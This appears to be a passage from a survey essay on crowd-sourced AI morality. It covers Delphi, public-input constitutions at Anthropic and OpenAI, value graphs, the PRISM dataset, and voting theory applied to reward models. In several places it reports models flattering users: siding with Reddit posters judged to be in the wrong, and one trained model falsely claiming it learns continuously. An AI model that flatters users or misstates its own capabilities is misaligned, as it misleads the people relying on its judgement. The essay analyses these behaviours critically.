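In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has published people's moral opinions since 1981 without trying to spread them. The comparison supports the principle that moral opinions can be reported neutrally, but a survey reports that a certain percentage of respondents in a certain country disapprove of something, whereas Delphi replied "It's wrong" without mentioning respondents, a country or a percentage. The developers could have made it output "Most of our annotators would call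 this wrong". That wording would have made the reply itself descriptive, as they intended, which is better than relying on a disclaimer elsewhere on the page.

It is less clear how much such verdicts influence people. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions (2025)* finds that people's reactions to an AI system's moral verdict depend on whether it matches their own beliefs and on their general attitude to AI. People may therefore defer to AI less than the critics fear, though a verdict that confirms someone's existing beliefs could still do harm.

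The descriptive defence is weakest where Delphi controls another system, as it did in one of Jiang and colleagues' experiments. A story-writing model proposed five versions of the next sentence, Delphi scored the story with each one added, and the program usually kept the version with the highest moral score. Human raters found the resulting stories kinder and fairer than those written without Delphi. The crowdworkers' judgements thus determined what a machine did. That may well be a good use of them, but the researchers made a normative decision when they chose to steer the stories towards what crowdworkers approve of.

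Talat and colleagues worry about who would be accountable for such a system. A crowdworker can defend or withdraw a judgement, but Delphi combines many people's judgements into verdicts that none of them gave, so nobody appears to be responsible for its mistakes. They would prefer developers to build in specific safeguards, as carmakers do with seat belts, rather than teach systems ethics. This works well for known dangers, but it is hard to see how a list of safeguards could cover everything people might ask of a general-purpose chatbot. That problem led Jiang and colleagues to moral common sense.

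The two sides also disagree about contradictions. Talat and colleagues argue that conflicting judgements are to be expected in a description of people's views but cannot produce a coherent guide to action. Jiang and colleagues call this "philosophically mistaken", because moral philosophers routinely start with inconsistent intuitions and revise them until they fit together. They take this method, known as reflective equilibrium, from John Rawls. In 1951 Rawls proposed looking for patterns in many people's judgements, and by 1971 he held that principles of justice must also correct those judgements. The reply is sound as philosophy, but Delphi performs only the first half of Rawls's method, as its developers admit, so it cannot detect the conflict between its two verdicts on torturing a cat.

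### The 2025 version

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) published a new account, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They keep the Rawlsian framework and the main results but concede a good deal about the limits of the data. The abstract describes Delphi as trained to predict the judgements "of US participants", and the article states that the Norm Bank comes mainly from educated, white crowdworkers. The researchers no longer claim that the judgements were diverse regardless of background. They acknowledge that they could not avoid some value-laden choices of their own, but maintain that learning from examples keeps these to a minimum.

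The main technical addition is a hybrid system that combines Delphi with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". Given the query "mass genocide for greater good", the system rewrites the phrase in several ways and splits it into parts. Delphi judges each part and each rewording, and a separate program applies the rules. The system then looks for conflicts, for example between approval of the whole phrase and disapproval of "mass genocide", and discards judgements to make the rest as consistent as possible. Its final verdict is negative.

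Compared with Delphi alone, the hybrid was 3.7% more accurate on morally charged questions that visitors had used to trip up the demo, and 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank. The rules thus made the system slightly worse at predicting crowdworkers' judgements but better at avoiding verdicts such as the one on genocide and jobs. The improvement came from principles the researchers selected, not from asking more people, although they had originally hoped to avoid selecting principles themselves.

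The new article firmly states that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's everyday decisions. It leaves open whether a successor might one day give moral advice, and says that theorists and society at large should debate the question.

### How later models compare with the crowd

The 2025 article also tests GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. Without worked examples, GPT-3.5 agreed with the Norm Bank 79.4% of the time and GPT-4 79.5%, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training does not fully teach a model to predict human moral judgement. The scores are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that Delphi had learned the Norm Bank's conventions in training and GPT-4 had not. For example, a model that did not call ketchup on a salad wrong would lose marks if a crowdworker had called it wrong.

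Among more recent models, larger ones come closer to the choices of the Moral Machine's visitors. But Cheng and colleagues found that on posts from r/AmITheAsshole, the source of much of the Norm Bank, models often sided with posters whom the community had judged to be in the wrong.

The two findings may be compatible. A dilemma about a self-driving car involves no user to please, whereas someone who posts a dispute on Reddit is asking for a verdict on themselves. A model could predict the crowd's opinion of a stranger quite accurately and still give a more flattering answer when that same person asks about themselves. Researchers could test this by presenting the same disputes in the first and third person.

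These comparisons also involve different crowds. The Moral Machine's visitors were mostly young, college-educated men from many countries, Reddit's judges were whoever chose to vote, and the Norm Bank's paid annotators were largely white Americans. High agreement with any of them shows that a model matches that group on those questions. Researchers can't tell whose judgements a model matches when groups disagree unless they know which group each rater belongs to, and two of the five datasets behind Delphi came without that information.

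## Trials that ask the public to write or choose principles

Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about a thousand members of the public how an AI system ought to behave, whereas the crowdworkers behind Delphi judged only people's actions.

One of the two main arguments for asking the public to write or choose an AI system's principles is that the people it affects have a claim to help shape it, whether or not they would design it better than its developer. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) adds that people who suffer a harm are well placed to recognise it, and that those whose writing trains language models have no real say in the result. It cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who thinks developers should look for principles widely held to be fair instead of trying to program in the true moral theory. People may accept a principle they dislike if everyone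 had the same chance to influence the choice.

The other argument for written principles is that people can inspect them. Anyone can read "Choose the response that is least scary" and say what is wrong with it, but if a chatbot is trained on a million ratings to avoid frightening people, critics have no written rule to object to. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes this point when it compares written principles with the opaque choices of crowdworkers.

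Neither argument shows that the public's principles would be correct. The first also depends on the moral premise that affected people should have a say, which a developer cannot establish by holding a consultation.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Huang and colleagues at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, ran their trial in 2023. It used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model using a written list of principles, called a constitution. A model compares two answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle from the list. These choices replace human judgements of which answer is less harmful, but training still uses human ratings to make the model helpful.

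A survey company recruited 1,002 adults in the United States to match the population in age, gender, income and geography, but its tools could not balance the sample by race. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted spam. They assumed that the filter would cause little bias, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. But the filter was much stricter than that, so the sample probably contained too many people with a strong interest in AI.

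Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of which they based on Anthropic's existing constitution. After 30 votes, participants could add their own statements for others to vote on. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 per participant.

Only 275 statements remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks, and anything irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because a chatbot could not do so. That was reasonable in 2023, but an AI agent with access to email could report a crime, and the consultation left out the moral question of whether it should.

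To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers used software to sort participants into groups who voted alike. It found two, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement s then received a score for "group-aware consensus":

GAC(s) = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

Suppose 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agree with a statement. About 83% of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.57, below the cut-off of 0.723. A statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support to pass.

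*Alignment as Jurisprudence* criticises the process as a kind of majority rule. The criticism is a little unfair, since a majority of 83% can lose. But the formula protects only a minority that the software identifies as a group. If 50 disabled participants, spread evenly across the two groups, all rejected a statement that everyone else accepted, the statement would score about 0.90 and pass easily.

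To set the cut-off, the researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. They did this partly to reduce the risk that training would fail. Three people then merged similar statements, and the team reworded the results as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The finished constitution had 75 principles.

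### What the public constitution contained

Some statements, such as "AI should be an ordained minister", failed because few people liked them. Others failed because the two groups disagreed. One put the common good above individual rights, and another put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. The researchers had written both as starting statements, and the finished constitution does not settle the conflict between them.

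Many of the principles that passed have the model choose the response with "the most good qualities" or the one that is "most acceptable", without defining these terms. Almost anybody can vote for such principles, because each voter can have a different idea of what is acceptable. To apply them, the model has to rely on what it learned about acceptability from its other training.

This also affects how to interpret the low level of conflict in the votes. On the researchers' index, 0 means everyone voted the same way and 1 means an even split. The median was 0.25, which is what a statement would score if 85% agreed and 10% disagreed. But people who agree that an AI system should be fair may still disagree about what it should tell someone who asks about affirmative action, so the votes may not support Huang and colleagues' suggestion that public participation could "transcend partisan divides".

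The public constitution shared roughly half its ideas with Anthropic's. It placed more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and it more often encouraged good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour. Four of Anthropic's principles concern offence to people from non-Western or less wealthy societies. None of the 75 public principles mentions such people specifically, although one of the starting statements called for respect for non-Western perspectives. The omission is not very surprising, because the sample was entirely American.

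### How the trained models differed

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models performed almost identically on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a test with questions about people in ambiguous situations. The difference was relatively large for disability, which the public constitution mentions explicitly.

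Another test compared the models' answers to opinion poll questions with Americans' answers. The public model resembled every political group slightly less than the standard model did, by two or three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. People with strong political views can still want a chatbot to stay out of politics, so a model that imitated these participants would have copied their views without following their wish for impartiality.

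Paid raters found no significant difference in helpfulness between the two models. The models differed by 22 points on the other score, but it is not certain which did better, because that score is called "harmlessness" in the paper's text and "harmfulness" in its results table. On the usual scale for such scores, a 22-point gap means that raters would choose the higher-scoring model about 53% of the time.

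The most revealing differences were in individual answers, though two of the researchers had designed the prompts to bring out such differences. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model declined to take a view. The public model also refused to tell "a very scary story about death", a refusal the researchers link to the principle about being "least scary". The person who proposed that principle may have been worried about menacing machines rather than scary stories.

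The public constitution also favours responses that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied that it was designed to learn continuously. The standard model answered, more accurately, that its knowledge came from its initial training and did not change with new experiences. A principle that sounds harmless in a vote seems to have produced a misleading answer, even though several other principles favour honesty. The researchers had left the model to resolve such conflicts.

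They also had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), which studies how to write and evaluate constitutions, noted that researchers still needed to investigate how closely models follow specific principles. A critic can easily read the public constitution, but has to examine the model's answers to find out how the principles affect them.

### OpenAI's collective alignment study

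OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) started from concrete answers instead of general statements. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the best answer might be a matter of opinion, ranking four answers to each prompt and explaining the ranking.

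To compare participants' views with the Model Spec, which they did not comment on directly, OpenAI gave the Spec to a reasoning model and had it rank the same answers. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

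The 80% agreement is weaker support for the Spec than it appears. Two unrelated rankings of the same answers would agree on half of all pairs on average. The Spec also leaves room for interpretation, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Participants may therefore have been agreeing partly with the preferences of earlier raters.

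OpenAI then turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model proposed changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. The researcher noticed some subtleties that the automated method missed, including one about indirect signs of suicidal intent, but could not have read the responses of a much larger group.

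OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally against its safety policy, product plans and practical constraints. It was less likely to change rules that stood higher in the Spec's order of authority.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, reproduces one of the adopted changes. The old wording allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The new wording allows political content for a broad audience on the same condition, and adds that this applies whatever the topic, politician or party. OpenAI did not adopt two proposals that were more permissive. Many participants wanted chatbots to write political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of mass political targeting. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI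 already favoured in principle but postponed until it had better safeguards.

The reason for refusing tailored political content is good. A participant who reads one tailored message sees a helpful answer, but not what would happen if a campaign sent a different message to each of ten million voters. OpenAI acknowledges that participants considered each answer in isolation, without weighing such risks. But it could have explained the risks to the same participants and asked them again. Some might have changed their minds, and OpenAI would have learned how many still disagreed.

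### Public input at OpenAI in 2026

Participants in the same study also rated criteria for a good answer to each prompt, and OpenAI published the criteria in January 2026. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) explains that people scored six criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could write their own. After language models removed unusable entries, 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria remained. A shorter version of the dataset keeps at most four highly rated criteria for each prompt and is meant to exclude any that conflict.

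In one prompt, a manager says that women are too emotional to lead and asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. On average, participants wanted the answer to state a clear moral objection to discrimination, and also to keep a neutral tone and not scold the user. The short version includes neither criterion. Its four criteria are that the chatbot should warn about legal penalties, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women leaders, and not encourage job advertisements for men only. Most people could accept all four, but they don't settle whether a chatbot should tell the manager that discriminating is wrong.

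To test the criteria, the researchers had 982 people rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. The answer that better satisfied the criteria won slightly more than 60% of individual comparisons, where chance would give 50%, and about 75% of comparisons based on the group's average ranking. The criteria therefore predict the group's overall preference fairly well, but any one person's only weakly. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants. OpenAI still determined the prompts, the answers, the ready-made criteria, the filter and the limit of four.

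It is unclear how much any of this influenced the October 2026 revision of the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March, says the company is investing in collective alignment as a form of public feedback. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives a different reason for the October revision, which is that as models become more capable, they need to understand human intentions and values well enough to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

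The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec is organised around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, and developers and users direct the models within them. A new passage explains how models should use conversations and memories to work out what a person wants. Users therefore have considerable influence over the answers they receive, but not over the rules that apply to everybody. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them philosophically and practically similar.

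### Asking which value is wiser

Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues propose a different question for participants. Their paper, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), distinguishes values from preferences, goals and norms. Participants' values are recorded on "values cards", and the method collects judgements about which of two cards is wiser in a given context. The result is a "moral graph", a network in which each link has the form

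(context, value 1, value 2)

and means that value 2 is wiser than value 1 in that context.

Suppose the context is a beginner asking for an opinion on a first novel. One card describes protecting the writer's confidence, and another describes helping the writer see the book as a stranger would. Ana might give a heart to a chatbot that flattered her brother, yet say on reflection that the second value is wiser. If enough people agree with her, the graph will rank candour higher in this context, although a reward model trained on hearts would score flattery higher. The link could point the other way in another context, such as when the writer has just been bereaved.

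This is a promising way to separate what people enjoy from what they endorse, but it works only if people can tell the difference. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often considered a flattering chatbot objective. The word "wiser" may encourage people to think harder, but a link in the graph still records their opinion. The developer also still has to make at least three decisions: which contexts to use, what counts as a values card, and how to turn the finished graph into training.

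Klingefjord and colleagues argue that something like the moral graph is necessary because a model that served only its operator's intentions would wage war or make addictive products if told to. The objection applies only partly to OpenAI's Spec, which also tells models to minimise harm. But OpenAI sets the Spec's limits on what users and developers may ask for, whereas a moral graph would draw those limits from the public.

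### Linking ratings to the people who gave them

Any of these methods could give different results with different participants. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) lets researchers study this by linking every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Its participants were 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, including samples designed to match the British and American populations.

*PRISM-X* (2026), a later study that uses the data, describes the procedure. Participants from 75 countries first answered questions about themselves and wrote a "constitution" of two to five sentences on how an AI system should behave. They then typed their own prompt and rated answers from up to four models on a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The slider corresponded to a scale from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. The conversation continued with the model they had rated highest.

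With this information, a researcher can calculate which model would win if only the ratings of women, or of people over 60, counted. They can also check whether people who ask for honesty in their constitutions give higher ratings to honest answers. Differences between groups need careful interpretation because participants chose their own topics. If people in Kenya rated a model lower than people in Denmark did, the Kenyan participants might have had different values, or they might have asked about Kenyan politics, on which the model was less reliable. The study also averages only 20 participants per country, and fewer outside Britain and the United States, which is far too few to represent most of the countries.

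A developer using the dataset must still decide whose ratings to use and how much weight to give each. *PRISM-X* studies fine-tuning models to individual preferences, which would avoid part of that choice. Personalisation would suit disagreements about tone or length. But it would also give more flattery to people who like it, and it cannot settle what a chatbot should do when the user's wishes affect someone else.

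### The decisions that developers kept

The table lists seven decisions in the two consultations about rules for a model, and who made them.

| Decision | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | Researchers | OpenAI |
| What participants judged | Researchers' statements, then participants' own | Prompts and answers supplied by OpenAI |
| Which rules to propose | Participants, subject to moderation | A researcher and a reasoning model |
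| Which proposals passed | Participants' votes, with the researchers' cut-off | OpenAI's internal review |
| Final wording | Researchers | OpenAI |
| How to resolve conflicts between rules | Left to the model | OpenAI |
| Whether to use the result | Anthropic | OpenAI |

Participants shared in three of the seven decisions in the first trial. In the second trial they made none of the seven, although their rankings and explanations informed the proposals.

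A simple count exaggerates the problem, because somebody has to recruit participants and edit what they write. Elected parliaments also leave most of the drafting to officials. However, voters can remove a government that ignores them, and the participants in these trials had no comparable power over Anthropic or OpenAI. Huang and colleagues report no vote on the finished constitution, and OpenAI did not check its final proposals with the people whose views they were supposed to reflect. Asking the same thousand people whether they recognised the final text as theirs would have been fairly cheap.

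## Theory of aggregation: what pooled judgements can reveal

Mathematics can help determine whether the judgements of a large group are a better guide than those of a small one. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, proved the best-known result, now called Condorcet's jury theorem.

### When a majority is likely to be right

Suppose three judges vote on whether a statement is true. Each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, more often than any one judge. With 101 such judges the figure is about 98%, and it approaches 100% as the group grows.

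Larger groups also make worse decisions by majority vote when each member is more likely to be wrong than right. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 35.2% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

The theorem therefore assumes that each judge is more likely to be right than wrong and that the judges' mistakes are independent. The second assumption rarely holds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, people who vote in secret and never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts.

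Suppose raters check a chatbot's answers to general-knowledge questions. On 70% of the questions the popular belief is correct, and each rater has a 75% chance of being right. The other 30% involve a popular misconception, and each rater's chance is only 25%. Each rater is right 60% of the time overall, and a majority of three is right about 64% of the time. Adding more raters can't raise this above 70%, because even a very large crowd gets nearly all the misleading questions wrong while getting nearly all the easy ones right, and its near-unanimity would make a developer more confident in the misconceptions.

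Coordinated voting does more damage. A hundred independent people who are right 60% of the time produce a correct majority about 97% of the time. If 31 others agree to vote for the wrong answer every time, this falls to about 13%. The correct answer leads by only 20 votes on average among the independent voters, so a bloc only has to outnumber that lead to make the majority wrong more often than right. In a very large group, a bloc of slightly more than a sixth of all voters is enough to make the majority almost always wrong.

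### Recovering the truth from a biased majority

A developer who knew how accurate each rater was could do better than a simple majority. When there are two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and mistakes are independent, the best rule gives a rater with accuracy p a weight of

ln(p / (1 − p))

A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, more than the combined weight of five raters who are right 60% of the time (5 × 0.405 = 2.03). A rater who is right 40% of the time gets a weight of −0.405, so their vote counts for the other side.

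The votes alone may not reveal which raters are accurate. Two independent raters who are each right 60% of the time agree on 52% of questions (0.6² + 0.4²), and so do two who are each right 40% of the time. The methods for filtering out trolls usually resolve this ambiguity by assuming that the larger group is accurate, which fails when that group is biased.

Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, propose checking raters against a few facts or rules that the developer has established independently. They call these axioms. Each rater's score is the true reward plus a systematic bias and some random noise. The biased raters include "sycophantic" ones, who reward a system for confirming what it or they already favour. At random moments the system compares every rater's score with the axiom's score and multiplies that rater's weight by

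exp(−η × |rater's score − axiom's score|)

where η controls how harshly it punishes a discrepancy. It then trains on the weighted average of everybody's scores.

In one test, a simulated agent moved around a grid containing a goal worth 20 points, lava worth −50 and "candy" worth almost nothing. Eight in ten raters gave the candy 10 points and the lava only −1, while the axiom set the lava at −50. If η is 0.1, one check on the lava cuts the biased raters' combined weight from 80% to about 3%. Agents trained on the mean or median score went for the candy, while the agent with the axiom learned to reach the goal safely.

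The method also taught a simulated robot to hop even when 80% of raters penalised it for moving. In a simpler test with ten options, Ghasemi and Crowley compared it with Dawid-Skene, a standard technique from 1979 that estimates raters' reliability from their agreement with one another. Dawid-Skene worked very well when 20% of raters were biased but failed once they became a majority. The new method still worked at 80% but also failed at 100%, because no unbiased raters remained.

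The proof that biased raters lose influence assumes that honest raters are closer to the axioms on average, by some fixed margin. A second result covers raters who adapt their lies to avoid detection. If the axiom's score equals the true reward on average, with a typical error of σ, then a rater who keeps a bias larger than 2σ will lose influence. The result doesn't cover smaller biases, so when the axioms are noisy, raters may be able to tell sizeable lies without losing influence.

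These assumptions are hard to meet with chatbots. In the grid, the axiom identified the raters who lied about the candy because they also lied about the lava. But someone who rewards a chatbot for praising their novel may still rate its chemistry answers accurately, so a check on chemistry would give more weight to their opinion of the novel. The axioms have to cover the subjects people are biased about, but developers often have no independent answers there. Ghasemi and Crowley consider the reliance on axioms written by hand to be their method's main limitation.

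Outside information may be necessary even with a single user. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results, while an AI system sees only the choices. Suppose the recipes on two cookery websites work 20% and 60% of the time, but the user remembers half the failures as successes, so the rates seem to be 60% and 80%. An unbiased user with the same initial beliefs would make the same choices if those were the real rates, so the system cannot tell the two users apart, however long it watches.

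The system can sometimes learn more by intervening. If it makes a user's favoured option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user will give up on it, while one who discounts unwelcome results may keep choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that such a test can identify a strong confirmation bias, though it can miss a bias that does not depend on the user's beliefs. A developer would also need a very good reason to make a product fail on purpose.

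### When raters want different things

In all these cases, the raters' judgements can be right or wrong. But raters can also disagree because they want different things. Suppose a chatbot has three answers to a question. A is a joke, B is a plain answer, and C is the plain answer at twice the length. From best to worst, 55% of the raters rank them A, B, C. The other 45% dislike the joke and rank them B, C, A.

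With three options, the Borda count gives 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third. The average scores are

A: 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × 0 = 1.10
B: 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.45
C: 0.55 × 0 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.45

B wins. If the developer removes C, a first place is worth 1 point and A wins by 0.55 to 0.45, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B and C had no chance of winning. A developer who wants the plain answer to win can therefore add a slightly worse copy of it to the list.

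There is some case for B, since nobody ranks it last and 45% of raters rank A last. Those raters place C between B and A, which the Borda count treats as a sign that they strongly prefer B to A. This is reasonable if the options are a fair sample of what the chatbot might write, but not if somebody chose C for its effect on the result.

A simple majority vote would choose A, which beats both rivals by 55% to 45%. But majority preferences can form a cycle. If three equal groups rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two-thirds of the raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, any rule for combining rankings into one that accepts every set of rankings and respects unanimous preferences must either let a third option affect the choice between two others or make one person a dictator. The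 voting system that Noothigattu and colleagues built from the Moral Machine data avoided the problem only by first averaging everyone's preferences into a single model.

### How a reward model counts votes

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's ratings but that the reward model does not receive as input, such as the rater's identity or the standard the rater had in mind. They prove that, under certain conditions, the reward model ranks options in the same order as the Borda count. Developers who train a reward model are therefore often holding a Borda election, though they usually don't think of it that way.

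The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair of options appearing equally often. It also assumes that the reward model can give each option any score, regardless of how it scores similar options. In practice, none of these conditions holds exactly, so the result describes a tendency.

The example illustrates the main idea of the proof. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to the raters' choices gives B a reward 0.53 higher than A's, and A a reward 0.99 higher than C's. The table compares the raters' choices with the probabilities these rewards imply.

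| Comparison | Raters' actual choices | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 55% | 37% |
| A preferred to C | 55% | 73% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 82% |

Every prediction is wrong because no single set of scores can represent both groups, but each option's predicted total is right. A's predicted wins add up to 0.37 + 0.73 = 1.10 and B's to 0.63 + 0.82 = 1.45, which are their Borda scores. Predicted totals always match Borda scores at the best fit. If an option's predicted total were too low, raising its reward would improve the fit, and if it were too high, lowering the reward would.

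If one option has a higher reward than another, it has a higher predicted chance of beating every common opponent and a better than even chance of beating the other option. Its predicted total of wins is therefore higher. Since the predicted totals equal the real ones, the option with more real wins must have the higher reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues also allow for a small penalty on large rewards, which does not change the order.

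The Borda count does not directly account for how much an answer matters to each person. In one of the researchers' examples, a chatbot advises school students on applying to college, and most of its users come from wealthy families. They would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose mentioning the grant reduces the benefit to each of the 80% who don't need it by 1 unit and increases the benefit to each of the other 20% by 10 units. The average gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units per user, but users rate against mentioning it by four to one.

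Better analysis of the same comparisons cannot fix this in general. Suppose one answer is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, a second answer is worth 3 to half the users and −1 to the rest, an average of 1. In another population, it is worth 1 to half the users and −3 to the rest, an average of −1. Users in both populations split 50–50 between the two answers, so even unlimited comparisons cannot show whether the second answer does more good than harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, the reward model's ranking does match the ranking by average benefit if the hidden differences between people affect every option in the same random way.

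The connection with voting also means that raters can sometimes gain by lying. If the 55% who like the joke pretended to prefer the long answer to the plain one, B's score would fall to 0.90 and C's would rise to 1.00, so A would win with 1.10. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that voters can sometimes benefit from false ballots under every voting rule with at least three possible winners, unless the rule involves chance or lets one voter decide the result. A single rater among thousands has little to gain by lying, and most don't know what else is on the list. An organised group might have enough influence and information to change the result.

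Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can see where people disagree. They tested it on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They first used GPT-3.5 to relabel half the examples so that the prompt no longer revealed which standard applied. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to elicit one. Ranking answers by the low end of their estimated range cut this to 13% and reduced accuracy on helpfulness by only two percentage points. This works well when disagreement signals danger, but it could also penalise a good answer just because people disagree about it.

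### How far training can fall short of average welfare

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much these failures can cost. They assign every user a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer, which represents how much good it does that user. A training method's distortion is

the best achievable average utility / the average utility the method achieves

in the worst case. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that the method can lose half the available benefit.

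Each user chooses between answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with the gap in rewards replaced by a constant β times the gap in that user's own utilities. This β measures how closely people's choices follow their interests, and is unrelated to the earlier β for the strength of training. When β is 5, a user who gets a utility of 1 from one answer and 0 from the other picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

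If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible answers. This is about 1.1 when β is 1, and 2.5 when β is 5. The limit holds even with infinitely many users.

The reason is that strong preferences have too little influence. Suppose β is 5 and 20% of users get a utility of 1 from one special answer and 0 from any other, while the remaining 80% get 0 from the special answer and 0.1 from any other. When the special answer is compared with another, the minority chooses it 99.3% of the time and the majority 38% of the time, so it wins almost exactly half overall. Its win rate therefore doesn't distinguish it from the other answers, even though its average utility is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's but moves the probability only four times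 as far from one half.

RLHF can do worse than this minimum. Without the penalty for moving away from the reference model, its worst-case distortion is at least roughly β when β is large, and at most the square of the formula above (6.4 when β is 5). With a limit on how far the model may move, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. For some ways of choosing which pairs to compare, it has no upper limit.

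The exponential loss can arise when raters mostly compare answers with one that the model hardly ever gives. Suppose Z is such an answer, and raters nearly always compare X or Y with Z. Most users like Z so much that they reject both X and Y almost every time, which hides their mild preference for X over Y. A tiny minority that loves Y can then push Y's reward above X's. The model has to stay close to its original behaviour, so training cannot switch it to Z and instead moves it towards Y, which hardly anybody wants. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF can fail this badly when raters compare answers in the same proportions as the model produces them.

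An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee throughout the analysis. It aims for a model whose answers would be preferred at least half the time, on average, over those of any other model the training constraints allow. In the earlier example, it would choose the joke whether or not C was on the list. Collecting several comparisons from each user and keeping them together might also help, because pooling can lose information contained in the pattern of one person's choices.

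These are worst cases, and they don't show how much welfare the users of any real chatbot have lost. Gölz and colleagues also take average utility as the goal, which is a moral choice. It requires putting different people's benefits on one scale, and it lets a large benefit to a few outweigh small losses to many. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If "utility" only means how much people like an answer, a method with no distortion would give flattery to everyone who enjoys it.

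### Questions of fact and choices of rule

Pooling judgements is most useful when the question has a correct answer that does not depend on the vote, such as whether a program runs or whether most people in a country prefer short answers. A developer can then test the raters on questions with known answers to see whether they are usually right and whether they share any mistakes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as controversial whether moral questions have correct answers. It adds that a jury theorem needs no grand theory of moral truth, since answers could be correct by a standard that a society had settled before the vote. Jiang and colleagues hoped that pooling judgements might bring Delphi closer to moral truth. If moral truths exist, that could happen, but only if people are right more often than wrong and do not share too many prejudices. There is no agreed set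 of correct answers to test this against, and agreement among people cannot show that they are usually right, because a crowd that is usually wrong about morality could agree just as often.

Many questions put to raters can be read in several ways. "Which answer is better?" could mean which is more accurate, which is better for the rater, or which is better for people in general. If everyone votes for what is best for them, a majority vote between two options can reveal which is better for more people, provided that most voters know their own interests. It can't reveal whether the minority loses more than the majority gains.

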